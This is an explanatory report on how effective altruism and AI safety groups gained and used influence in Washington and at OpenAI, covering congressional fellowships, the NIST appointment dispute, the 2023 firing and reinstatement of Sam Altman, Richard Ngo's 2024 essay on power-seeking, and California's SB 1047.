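Hiday replied that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Some Horizon fellows worked on present problems. Zwetsloot mentioned one who had helped run the government's free COVID-19 test programme, and others who had studied how to audit AI tools for equity. Biden's order also had sections on civil rights, workers and privacy, so RAND's contribution did not push those subjects out of the year's most important AI policy.

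The critics had a stronger case about resources. In September 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and other groups held a briefing on AI and civil rights at the Capitol, and Senator Cory Booker attended. These groups had nothing like Open Philanthropy's network of grantees. Raji said effective altruists were better coordinated because they were "so homogenous in their ideology". Her own allies were a loose group with several priorities. Congress passed no broad law on either present or future harms in 2023 or 2024, so it is hard to show that the two sides' unequal access led to unequal results.

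### Fellows paid for by technology companies

Two months after his first article, Bordelon reported that technology companies were also helping to pay for AI advisers in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which had placed scientists in government for 50 years, had created a special group of six AI fellows. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money. Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, each took an AAAS fellow as well.

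Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive, had suggested the idea to the head of AAAS at a dinner in July. He then asked friends at the companies for money, and the fellows started in October. Mundie said he had acted on his own initiative and that good policy required talking to people who built the technology. AAAS said the companies had no say over who became a fellow or where they worked. Horizon had defended its relationship with Open Philanthropy in much the same way.

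Horizon gave $150,000 to help launch the AAAS programme, so the safety network and the AI companies were both funding it. Cause IQ, which compiles nonprofits' filings, also lists a $240,000 grant from Horizon to TechCongress, an older fellowship that avoids corporate money.

| Programme | Placements by late 2023 | Who paid | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | More than a dozen AI posts | Mostly philanthropic donors, with Open Philanthropy as first funder | AI and biotechnology |
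| AAAS AI fellows | Six | Five technology companies (about 35%), foundations, nonprofits and individuals | AI |
| TechCongress | Nearly 100 since its founding in 2015 | Foundations such as Knight and Ford | Technology in general |

Stretton objected to company money in the same terms he had used about Horizon. He said people would be alarmed if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee. Zach Graves, who ran the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center technology group, was especially critical of two fellows at the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation whose posts were "presented by" Google and Facebook. He thought this arrangement was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical. But he said outside fellowships could be the least bad option while Congress refused to pay for its own experts.

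Company funding weakens the claim that effective altruists had invented a new way into Congress, but it doesn't answer the objection to either group's fellows. Horizon was also more open to criticism in one respect, because its first money came from a single donor with a well-known view of AI. TechCongress tried to avoid this problem by recruiting people with a general interest in technology. Its founder, Travis Moore, said he considered it a red flag when an applicant wanted to work only on AI.

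Fellowships also had high turnover, which better disclosure would not fix. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, pointed out that fellows usually leave within a year or two, so offices keep having to find new ones. Zwetsloot agreed that fellowships were no substitute for permanent experts and hoped they would eventually become unnecessary.

### The disputes at NIST and Cruz's letter

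The Biden administration put the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research through the institute. They questioned how it would choose the recipients and criticized the quality of some AI safety research. Press reports connected their concern to a planned partnership with RAND. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* (2024) described members of both parties demanding more transparency about the links between effective altruism, RAND and the institute.

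The House Science Committee had its own Horizon fellow, and its spokesperson had told Bordelon that the fellow was advancing the committee's priorities. The committee's leaders evidently did not object to all outside help, which makes their letter harder to dismiss as hostility to the field. The letter shows that they were concerned about a process, but it does not establish that NIST had favoured RAND.

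In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff were close to revolt over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, the researcher who had also advised Britain's taskforce. Unnamed sources said some staff were threatening to resign because they feared his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The Daily Beast, in an article openly hostile to the movement, repeated the report, calling the dispute a "mutiny", and said Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had fast-tracked his appointment.

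Raimondo confirmed part of the story in April by naming Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. Only anonymous sources have described the revolt, and no resignations over the appointment became public. Christiano was well qualified, having helped develop a method that companies use to train chatbots from people's feedback. The reported objection was mainly about legitimacy. He had estimated a roughly 50% chance of disaster once AI reached human level, and some colleagues apparently doubted that someone with that view and those connections should shape a neutral agency's work.

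By September 2024 the controversy had become more partisan. In his letter, Cruz demanded that RAND explain its role in the executive order and identify every employee who had worked on it. He described AI safety standards as a route to censorship, and wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Cruz wanted less regulation of AI, but his footnotes repeatedly cited Bordelon's reporting, which had begun with complaints from researchers worried about bias and privacy.

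At the same time, IBM and Meta led a loose lobbying campaign against strict AI rules, joined by Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. Representative Ted Lieu, who had once said advanced AI "freaked" him out, was now unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on it. The companies' commercial interests are enough to explain this campaign, so it is weak evidence that AI safety organizations lost legitimacy. The House committee's letter is stronger evidence, because the committee objected to how public money would be awarded.

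### Horizon under the Trump administration

Horizon kept its access after Trump returned to office. In autumn 2025, the Washington Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon had also placed fellows at the White House, the Defense and Commerce departments, and the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of advanced AI chips. Many effective altruists support such limits because they worry about China's military use of AI and its weaker safeguards. Banks's office would not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. But many national security conservatives want the same limits, and Banks could easily have reached that position without a fellow. A person close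 to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows were sceptical of both export controls and effective altruism.

Horizon also strengthened its conservative connections, running an AI policy workshop in 2026 with Graves's Foundation for American Innovation. Harvard's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) notes that earlier participants had gone on to Horizon's fellowship or to the foundation's own fellowship for conservatives. In a job notice from early that year, Horizon said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable evaluation by the donor group Founders Pledge, had found that every fellow who finished one of the early placements remained in policy or public service. Horizon put the figure at over 90% in 2026.

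In July 2026, Horizon was recruiting experienced specialists to work on AI security in the executive branch as soon as possible. According to *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026), pay for senior fellows started at $250,000. That is about what a cabinet secretary earns. Zwetsloot had said in 2023 that paying too much could attract people who would never accept a government salary, but in the new programme Horizon put immediate expertise ahead of that concern.

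In 2026, Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, defended outside-funded appointments by pointing out that Biden and Trump had both used the 1970 law to hire AI experts. Horizon's advertisements that summer listed the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department) among the places where former fellows worked. By September, Nolan and Forlini reported, the department's research chief was calling effective altruism's ideology "dangerous".

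## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman, November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the four had ties to effective altruism. Four days later the board agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors stepped down.

Safety advocates had wanted influence inside the leading laboratories since at least 2017, when Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came with a board seat. The dismissal tested how much influence such a seat gave once directors and management were in open conflict.

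### What the board controlled

The board got its unusual powers in 2019, when OpenAI created a company to raise money. OpenAI (2019) expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, so it offered investors and employees a capped return. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Investors agreed in writing that the company's duty to its mission came before their profits. The mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

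The directors had no similar duty to investors. Only a minority of them could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. *Non-profit motives*, an article from the time of the crisis, reports that a majority of directors could add or remove members and that the board remained "answerable only to itself". Microsoft had pledged up to $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

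The directors could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval, but they could not force employees to keep working, Microsoft to supply computing power, or investors to put in more money. OpenAI depended on this cooperation far more in 2023 than in 2019, because it had grown from about 100 employees to 770 and had millions of users. A share sale that valued the company at $86 billion was due to close within weeks, so employees who owned shares had a lot to lose.

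### Who the directors were

The OpenAI board had eight members in 2019, including Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. After several departures, it had six by November 2023. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, the EA umbrella charity. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, worried a great deal about advanced AI escaping human control, but neither he nor D'Angelo was known as an effective altruist. Removing Altman required four of the six votes, so Toner and McCauley needed both Sutskever and D'Angelo.

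Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

Altman also tried to have Toner removed from the board after she co-wrote a paper that criticized OpenAI's safety practices, according to a Bloomberg report cited in OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*. Sutskever remembered the paper as praising Anthropic, a competitor, and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish it. He supported removing her at one point, but within weeks he voted with her to remove Altman.

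### Five days in November

The directors told Altman he was fired on a video call on Friday afternoon, without Brockman. They had told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, the night before, because they wanted her as interim chief executive. Microsoft had about a minute's notice. In their public statement, the directors wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for them to do their job (OpenAI (2023)). They removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay at the company, but he resigned that evening.

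On Saturday, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told employees that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance, finances, safety or security. Fortune (2023) cited a Forbes report that investors planned to join Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and withholding computing power.

Altman came to the office on Sunday wearing a visitor's badge, while the two sides negotiated. In *OpenAI*, a record compiled during the crisis, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cited press reports that the directors had agreed in principle to resign. The talks stalled over who would replace them and whether the board would publicly clear Altman of wrongdoing. That night the directors appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive. Shear was a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch and had argued for slowing down AI development. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees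 who wanted to follow them.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The employees wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and had never provided written evidence for their allegations. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever, who had publicly apologized that morning, also signed.

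OpenAI announced late on Tuesday that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would chair it, and the other members would be the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. When OpenAI made the deal official on November 29, it also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer's seat, according to Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023).

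### Why the directors gave so few reasons

Much of the directors' evidence had come from Murati. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #12*, discussing a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* account, that the directors were counting on her support and felt unable to reveal that she was their main source. He added that this did not explain why they failed to discuss it with Murati herself.

The directors were also used to secrecy. Sutskever had sent his complaints to the three independent directors in a disappearing email because he feared leaks. He kept Altman out of the discussions because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". If he was right, silence before the vote may have been necessary. But afterwards it left the directors asking 770 people to accept the loss of a familiar leader on the word of directors many of them hardly knew. Even Sutskever had little contact with Toner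 or McCauley that year, and he saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met.

Lightcap's memo weakened the board's position because it ruled out the explanations that employees would probably have found most serious, and the directors offered nothing more specific. According to Solis (2023), a business commentator hostile to the directors, Shear threatened to quit unless he saw evidence for the dismissal. Investors, journalists and employees had to infer the motive, and many concluded that it was effective altruism.

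### How it became an "EA coup"

On the day of the settlement, the Semafor article *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (Matsakis and Albergotti, 2023) described the industry's turn against EA and connected the crisis to directors who shared the movement's concern for safety and clashed with Altman's drive for growth. Mowshowitz found that investors and founders online almost unanimously condemned the board. Many predicted that the affair would permanently discredit EA and any concern about AI safety. He wrote that he had heard such predictions every week, but this time they were "several orders of magnitude louder and more credible".

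People inside OpenAI were using the word "coup" too. Asked about it during the crisis, Sutskever said he understood the choice of word but disagreed, because the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. McCauley later testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup," according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Elon Musk's lawyers eventually alleged that Microsoft had helped engineer a coup against the old board.

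Attributing the dismissal to effective altruism (EA) was a reasonable guess in November 2023. Two of the directors had EA ties, a third was leading research on controlling superhuman AI, and they had replaced Altman with Emmett Shear, who wanted AI development to slow down. But Shear had asked why the directors acted before he took the job, and he had already contradicted part of this explanation by writing that they did not remove Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety".

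### What the later evidence supports

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the previous board dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the previous board's public statement had described its reasons accurately and that the board was entitled to dismiss him, though his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board had rushed the decision without warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond.

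OpenAI never published the full report, and the directors on the committee that commissioned it had joined the board under the settlement that brought Altman back. However, Taylor told reporters that the review had found the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

In a podcast interview that May, transcribed in *Helen Toner ex-OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT*, Toner said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company, and that he had misinformed them about the company's safety processes. She and McCauley also criticized OpenAI in *The Economist*, where Taylor and Summers replied that they did not accept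 the pair's claims, citing WilmerHale's review.

The two sides disagreed less than this exchange suggests. Toner accused Altman of being dishonest with the board, and WilmerHale had not ruled that out. Directors with a safety mission depend on what the chief executive tells them, so if they stop believing him they can no longer oversee safety, even when no particular product has alarmed them. This is probably why outsiders saw the dismissal as a safety dispute, while the directors who voted for it saw it as a question of honesty.

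More evidence came from the 2024 lawsuit in which Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, accused Altman and others of betraying the nonprofit's mission. At the trial in spring 2026, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that Murati, who had no known EA ties, said Altman told different people opposite things. Altman denied trying to deceive the board and said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings", according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*.

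Sutskever's testimony both helped and hurt the directors. He confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and that the independent directors, probably D'Angelo, had asked him for it. But most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and he had not spoken to several people he had named as witnesses. "It didn't occur to me," he said. The memo touched on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through OpenAI's safety review. Sutskever had thought he knew Altman's position on this, but later realized he did not. He said he had thought, when he wrote the memo, that the board should dismiss Altman. Looking back, he called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters".

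Sutskever's account of the following weekend is the best support for the EA reading. That Saturday or Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. The Amodeis joined a call and sounded excited, but they raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. OpenAI's lawyer used the deposition to trace Toner's connections through Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky to Anthropic's founders.

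Those connections were real, and a merger would have put OpenAI under people who had left it to found a competitor. But Sutskever was the only director who opposed the idea, so D'Angelo apparently didn't object either. OpenAI had also said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values to avoid a dangerous race. By Sutskever's account, the talks began after the dismissal, when investors and executives were already trying to reverse it. The talks show what some directors were prepared to do in a crisis, but they are weak evidence of why the board dismissed Altman.

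The court did not rule on the merits of Musk's claims. The advisory jury took less than two hours to conclude unanimously that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). The Free Press Journal's *The judge, jury never actually ruled on the merits* reported that Musk said he would appeal. The testimony about Altman's firing was given under oath, and some of it embarrassed the witnesses themselves, but no court has ruled on Altman's honesty.

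The evidence supports calling the dismissal a revolt by directors and senior executives who distrusted Altman. Effective altruists were among them, and the dismissal needed all four votes, including theirs. But Sutskever had had the idea for at least a year, and most of the supporting material came from Murati.

### What people learned from it

Many investors and founders concluded that people who fear AI should not control an AI company. They could point to a meeting where executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner answered that this would be consistent with the mission. Employees quoted the remark in their letter, and Sutskever confirmed its substance under oath. It appalled people who had spent years building the company, but it was a defensible reading of OpenAI's mission. Brockman himself had once said that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it" (quoted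 in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*). Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he was certain that they did not exist in November 2023.

The four directors also did not all share the same view of AI. D'Angelo had no known ties to effective altruism but voted with the others to dismiss Altman, and he kept his seat. His vote suggests that a director outside the movement could find the case against Altman persuasive.

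Others thought the directors were right about Altman but explained themselves badly. Mowshowitz called the removal "massively botched" in 2023. After reading the *Journal*'s account in 2025, he wrote that any responsible board would have voted for it if the reported facts were true. A fuller explanation might have won over some of the staff, but Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence better than almost anyone, and both still signed the employees' letter once the company's survival was in doubt.

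A third group concluded that legal control achieves little without support from the people it governs. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", a misjudgement he made despite working with them every day. Microsoft's offer to hire them then made it easier for them to leave. One reader of Mowshowitz's record predicted that whenever a nonprofit laboratory tried to slow down, a giant company would hire away its staff.

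Nobody learned how many employees would really have left, though on Monday the directors were prepared to find out. In their letter, the signers wrote that they "may choose to resign", but also that they would do so "imminently" unless the directors gave in. According to Fortune (2023), one of OpenAI's investors helped draft the letter. The signatures therefore reflected some mixture of loyalty to Altman, fear for the company, money and pressure from colleagues, in proportions that can't be determined from the total of 747.

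Messages between employees that week would help to separate these explanations. Better communication might have saved the board if employees wavered mainly because nobody would tell them what Altman had done, but not if they would have signed the letter anyway to protect their jobs and shares. Evidence that Toner or McCauley had discussed a merger with Anthropic before the dismissal would strengthen the investors' case, because it would suggest that the two directors wanted more than an honest chief executive. WilmerHale's full report might settle some of these questions. The best comparison would be a similar board that dismissed a popular chief executive and published its evidence the same day, but there is no such case among the leading AI companies.

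### The new board and the 2025 restructuring

In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board, and OpenAI added three directors from large organizations, including a former head of the Gates Foundation. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that the replacement directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

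The dismissal also put the nonprofit's control in question. On the day OpenAI formally reinstated him, Altman said the new board's highest priority was to explore changes in governance, including whether a nonprofit should remain in charge. Late in 2024, investors put in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. OpenAI wrote in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

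The Not For Private Gain letter objected that the founders had given OpenAI a legally enforceable duty to put the public ahead of investors. After almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI completed a compromise in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest, with no cap on their returns.

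David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk as a paid expert, argued that the nonprofit had given up a lot without properly valuing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake had grown to an estimated $200 billion, and asked what part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more.

OpenAI would probably have needed a simpler structure anyway because it needed so much capital, but the dismissal made investors' worries concrete. During the crisis, an executive at an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund said the chaos showed why it was "very difficult to underwrite these companies". Yet the Foundation kept its formal power to appoint the company's directors and replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. To use that power, it would need the cooperation from employees and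 suppliers that the old board lacked. Most of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board.

### Trust in safety advocates afterwards

Safety staff inside OpenAI lost influence. Sutskever left in May 2024 and later said he had a new vision better suited to a new company. By the end of that year, OpenAI had decided to disband both the team he had helped lead and Campbell's team, which studied whether the world was ready for AGI. Campbell left because she saw no other role there that would let her do this work. It is hard to say how much of this resulted from Altman's dismissal, since she had also watched the company grow steadily more commercial.

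Some effective altruists lost trust in the AI companies and argued that the movement should confront them instead of courting them. Meanwhile, Toner became more influential in government. She told TIME (2024) that more senior officials had asked for her views that year than in any previous year. She and McCauley now argued that companies could not be left to govern themselves, and their best example was their own failure to control OpenAI.

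OpenAI's leaders did not permanently reject safety researchers. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee, and Taylor praised his technical judgment. Christiano had led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021, and his EA ties had reportedly caused the 2024 dispute at NIST.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term" and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. He said that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they could verify. He has a vote on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's. He also kept his job as a government adviser on AI, which had included evaluating advanced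 models, but to avoid a conflict of interest he had to withdraw from all model evaluations, including those of OpenAI's competitors.

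## The 2024 dispute over whether the field seeks too much power

In July 2024, eight months after OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated Sam Altman, Richard Ngo, a researcher on the company's governance team, argued that AI safety groups were causing some of the opposition they faced. He published *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) on the field's online forums as a personal post that OpenAI had not reviewed. He added a note about his employer after readers complained that the post lacked one.

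Ngo had made the argument before. Euan McLean interviewed him and 16 other AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024). Others shared his concern. Eight of the 17 thought the field was too insular, and Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, condemned its hopes of succeeding through "elite shady back-room deals". McLean chose people partly for the variety of their views, so the count is weak evidence about the whole field.

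### Three claims about power

Ngo started by claiming that the field is "structurally power-seeking", whatever its motives. His examples were raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, trying to control which values AI systems learn, favoring people who worry about AI when hiring and awarding grants, withholding research and model weights, and recruiting students, some still in high school. He was not accusing anyone of selfishness, and he accepted that getting anything done requires some power. But outsiders can't see motives, and a selfless group would often act the same way as a selfish one.

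He thought the field sought power more than most advocacy groups did. Its members judge actions by their results, and power helps achieve almost any result. Many believe that the rest of the world will act too late and that somebody therefore needs a central plan. The field also focuses on like-minded elites, partly because it is new and its subject is abstract.

Ngo then argued that the world has "strong defense mechanisms" against people who seem to be gaining power. Even when the arguments for a policy are good, people ask who would end up stronger. He considered this a useful habit, because anyone who wants power can usually find a good argument for having it. His examples of these defenses included attacks on billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism about AI safety, complaints from AI ethics researchers about whose values AI would follow, and effective accelerationism, a movement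 that wants to develop AI as fast as possible. But he warned against overreacting, because bad publicity is easy to overrate and avoiding it often does more harm than putting up with it.

He also predicted that people who took advanced AI seriously early on could later turn their money and contacts into far more power. But as others saw what was at stake, people who were extremely good at winning power struggles would join in. Strategies that depended on gaining power would have larger possible gains and losses and become harder to carry out.

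### Legitimacy and competence as remedies

Ngo recommended more work that people would recognize as legitimate, such as informing the public or designing safeguards against using AI to concentrate power. He also wanted the field to care less about whether decision-makers already feared AI and more about whether they were broadly competent, because he thought events would persuade capable people in time.

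Lukas Gloor, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that concern and competence were so separate. He suggested that someone who still dismissed AI risk probably lacked some important kind of competence, especially if they worked with the technology. Ngo agreed, but thought that people who took the risk seriously were usually good at following abstract ideas and less good at "operating in complex fast-moving environments".

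In a later addition to the post, Ngo told readers to stop thinking it was their job to "ensure" that AI goes well. A person with that aim has to control everyone who might spoil the plan. When people resist, he or she becomes more worried and seeks even more control.

In the discussion, Ngo suggested as a rule of thumb that a policy proposal should leave about a fifth of the problem alone, because trying to cover that last fifth would provoke disproportionate resistance. For example, someone who mainly feared the big laboratories should basically ignore open-source AI, models that anyone can download and modify. He admitted that his remedies had a drawback, since an organization that put legitimacy first would find it harder to get its ideas adopted when others disagreed.

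### What his readers objected to

Several readers responded by pointing out that Ngo worked at OpenAI. One wrote that OpenAI was seeking more power than any group in history, and that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was an attempt to stop him and his colleagues. Another compared him to a tobacco company's employee, who could give anti-smoking campaigners sincere and useful advice but ought to say where he worked. Ngo replied that AI companies were indeed strongly power-seeking, that this largely explained why the public distrusted them, and that everyone already knew it.

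Ngo's list of defence mechanisms does not distinguish the suspicions of people with nothing to gain from the attacks of companies and investors protecting their profits.

Other readers thought Ngo was making ordinary advocacy sound sinister. Few people would say Alice is seeking power if she goes to a networking event in the hope of finding a job in housing policy. Ngo answered that one event obviously isn't power-seeking, just as one grain of sand isn't a heap, but that pitching herself to every powerful person she could find would be. He was describing a pattern, which he thought was stronger in AI safety than elsewhere. When a reader asked whether he was sure the field sought more power than the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society, he said he wasn't, and that such different movements were hard to compare.

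Another objection was that "the AI safety community" is not one actor. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong. He said that Lightcone did not share a power base with most of the effective altruists working on AI in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy could not fund Lightcone, and Habryka had taken steps to make the effective altruism community shut down or disappear. Ngo compared him to an Episcopalian explaining to an atheist that he has nothing to do with the Baptists. Despite the quarrels that insiders notice, outsiders see two groups that warn about the same danger and support many of the same laws.

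Both men had a point. Lightcone and Open Philanthropy do make separate decisions, but a legislator who distrusts one may well distrust the other.

The hardest objection for Ngo came from people who thought there was too little time for anything else. One argued that neither broadly competent leaders nor a more legitimate movement would be enough, and that people with a rare combination of views and abilities needed to hold power, within limits agreed in advance. Will Aldred, on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that the field should get better at winning power struggles. Ngo thought that such conclusions came partly from a bias. People easily persuade themselves that a crisis requires putting them in charge, and outsiders can't distinguish that error from a correct judgement. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that those who thought time was short were wrong. If they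 were right, seeking power would still provoke resistance, but it might be worth doing anyway.

Ngo's description of what the field does still holds despite these objections, since it fits the grants, board seats and fellowships of the previous decade well. Nobody in the discussion measured whether other movements seek less power, so that comparison remains a guess. People do resist groups that seem to be gaining power, but Ngo didn't show how much of the opposition to AI safety came from that resistance. His forecast has held up best, since by September 2026 the US government was attacking effective altruism by name.

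### Why separate groups may seek too much

If AI safety groups share a reputation but decide separately how much influence to seek, each may seek more than is good for the groups as a whole. A simple example with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose an organization could gain 10 units of influence, for example by placing an adviser with an important senator. The move has a 30% chance of causing a backlash, in which the organization would lose 15 units and other groups in the field would lose 40.

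| | Gain | Expected cost of backlash | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organization | 10 | 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 | +5.5 |
| The whole field | 10 | 0.3 × (15 + 40) = 16.5 | −6.5 |

The organization goes ahead because its gain of 10 exceeds its expected loss of 4.5. The field as a whole gains 10 but can expect to lose 16.5. With these numbers, the organization would go ahead at any chance of backlash below 67%, even though the field could expect a net loss at any chance above 18%.

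If ten such organizations all go ahead, and the damage from each backlash falls evenly on the other nine, each organization gains 5.5 from its own move and loses 12 from the others' moves, leaving it 6.5 worse off. An organization that held back while the others acted would do worse, losing the full 12. This can happen even if no one is greedy or foolish. Leicht, a writer on AI policy, warned of a similar danger in 2026, saying that money flowing into AI politics "too narrowly and visibly" could galvanize opponents and "burn the entire issue area".

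The example leaves out several things that could reverse the answer. The other groups may share in the gain as well as the damage, so if the adviser helped pass a law worth more than 6.5 units to them, the move would be good for the field. Some of the backlash might also have come anyway. If the move raised the chance of a backlash from 20% to 30%, it would add only 5.5 units of expected damage, and the field should welcome it. The model also treats each backlash as separate, although a second scandal may do more harm than the first because people have begun to see a pattern.

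The model also ignores funders. A donor that supports most of the groups would feel most of the damage, so it has a reason to restrain them. Open Philanthropy was in that position, but relying on it to restrain the groups would have given more power to a donor that critics already considered too powerful. And the model counts only what the field gains and loses, not whether the public would benefit from the senator's new adviser.

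### California's SB 1047

California's legislature was already considering a bill that could test Ngo's argument. Senate Bill 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would require developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model to write and follow a plan for preventing mass casualties or similarly severe damage. According to The American Prospect, the state's attorney general could sue such a developer if its model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety and it had ignored its plan or fallen short of the industry's best practices.

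The bill's three main sponsors outside the legislature were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit. The Center for AI Safety, which had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, set up the lobbying arm partly because legislators, including Wiener, kept asking for help. Its policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, said it gave technical advice while Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. So the field did not force its involvement on Wiener, although it had an organization ready to help when he asked.

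Ngo thought most proposals for AI safety regulation were structurally power-seeking because they would let safety advocates decide which models to allow. SB 1047 fits that description only loosely. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, legislators changed the bill to put a nine-member board in charge. The governor and the legislature would have appointed its members, who might have included people from the field.

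OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which made it hard to believe some critics' claim that it was an attempt by the largest AI companies to shut out competitors. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, endorsed the bill days after discussing it with Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director and an adviser to xAI.

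The objection about open models was more serious. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that many critics expected the bill to harm the people who build and share them. Wiener answered that he had listened to open-source developers, and he pointed to amendments that limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer". Ngo said he knew several principled libertarians who had moved towards the accelerationists because both opposed SB 1047. He also thought the field's hostility to open-source AI had helped turn accelerationism from a group of anonymous Twitter accounts into a political force. Another participant doubted this, arguing that people who want the fastest possible progress would have fought any serious regulation.

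### Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan

On July 16, the day Ngo's post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company Gray Swan launched publicly with tools for making AI models safer. Hendrycks, a co-founder, had helped craft SB 1047 and had testified for it two weeks earlier.

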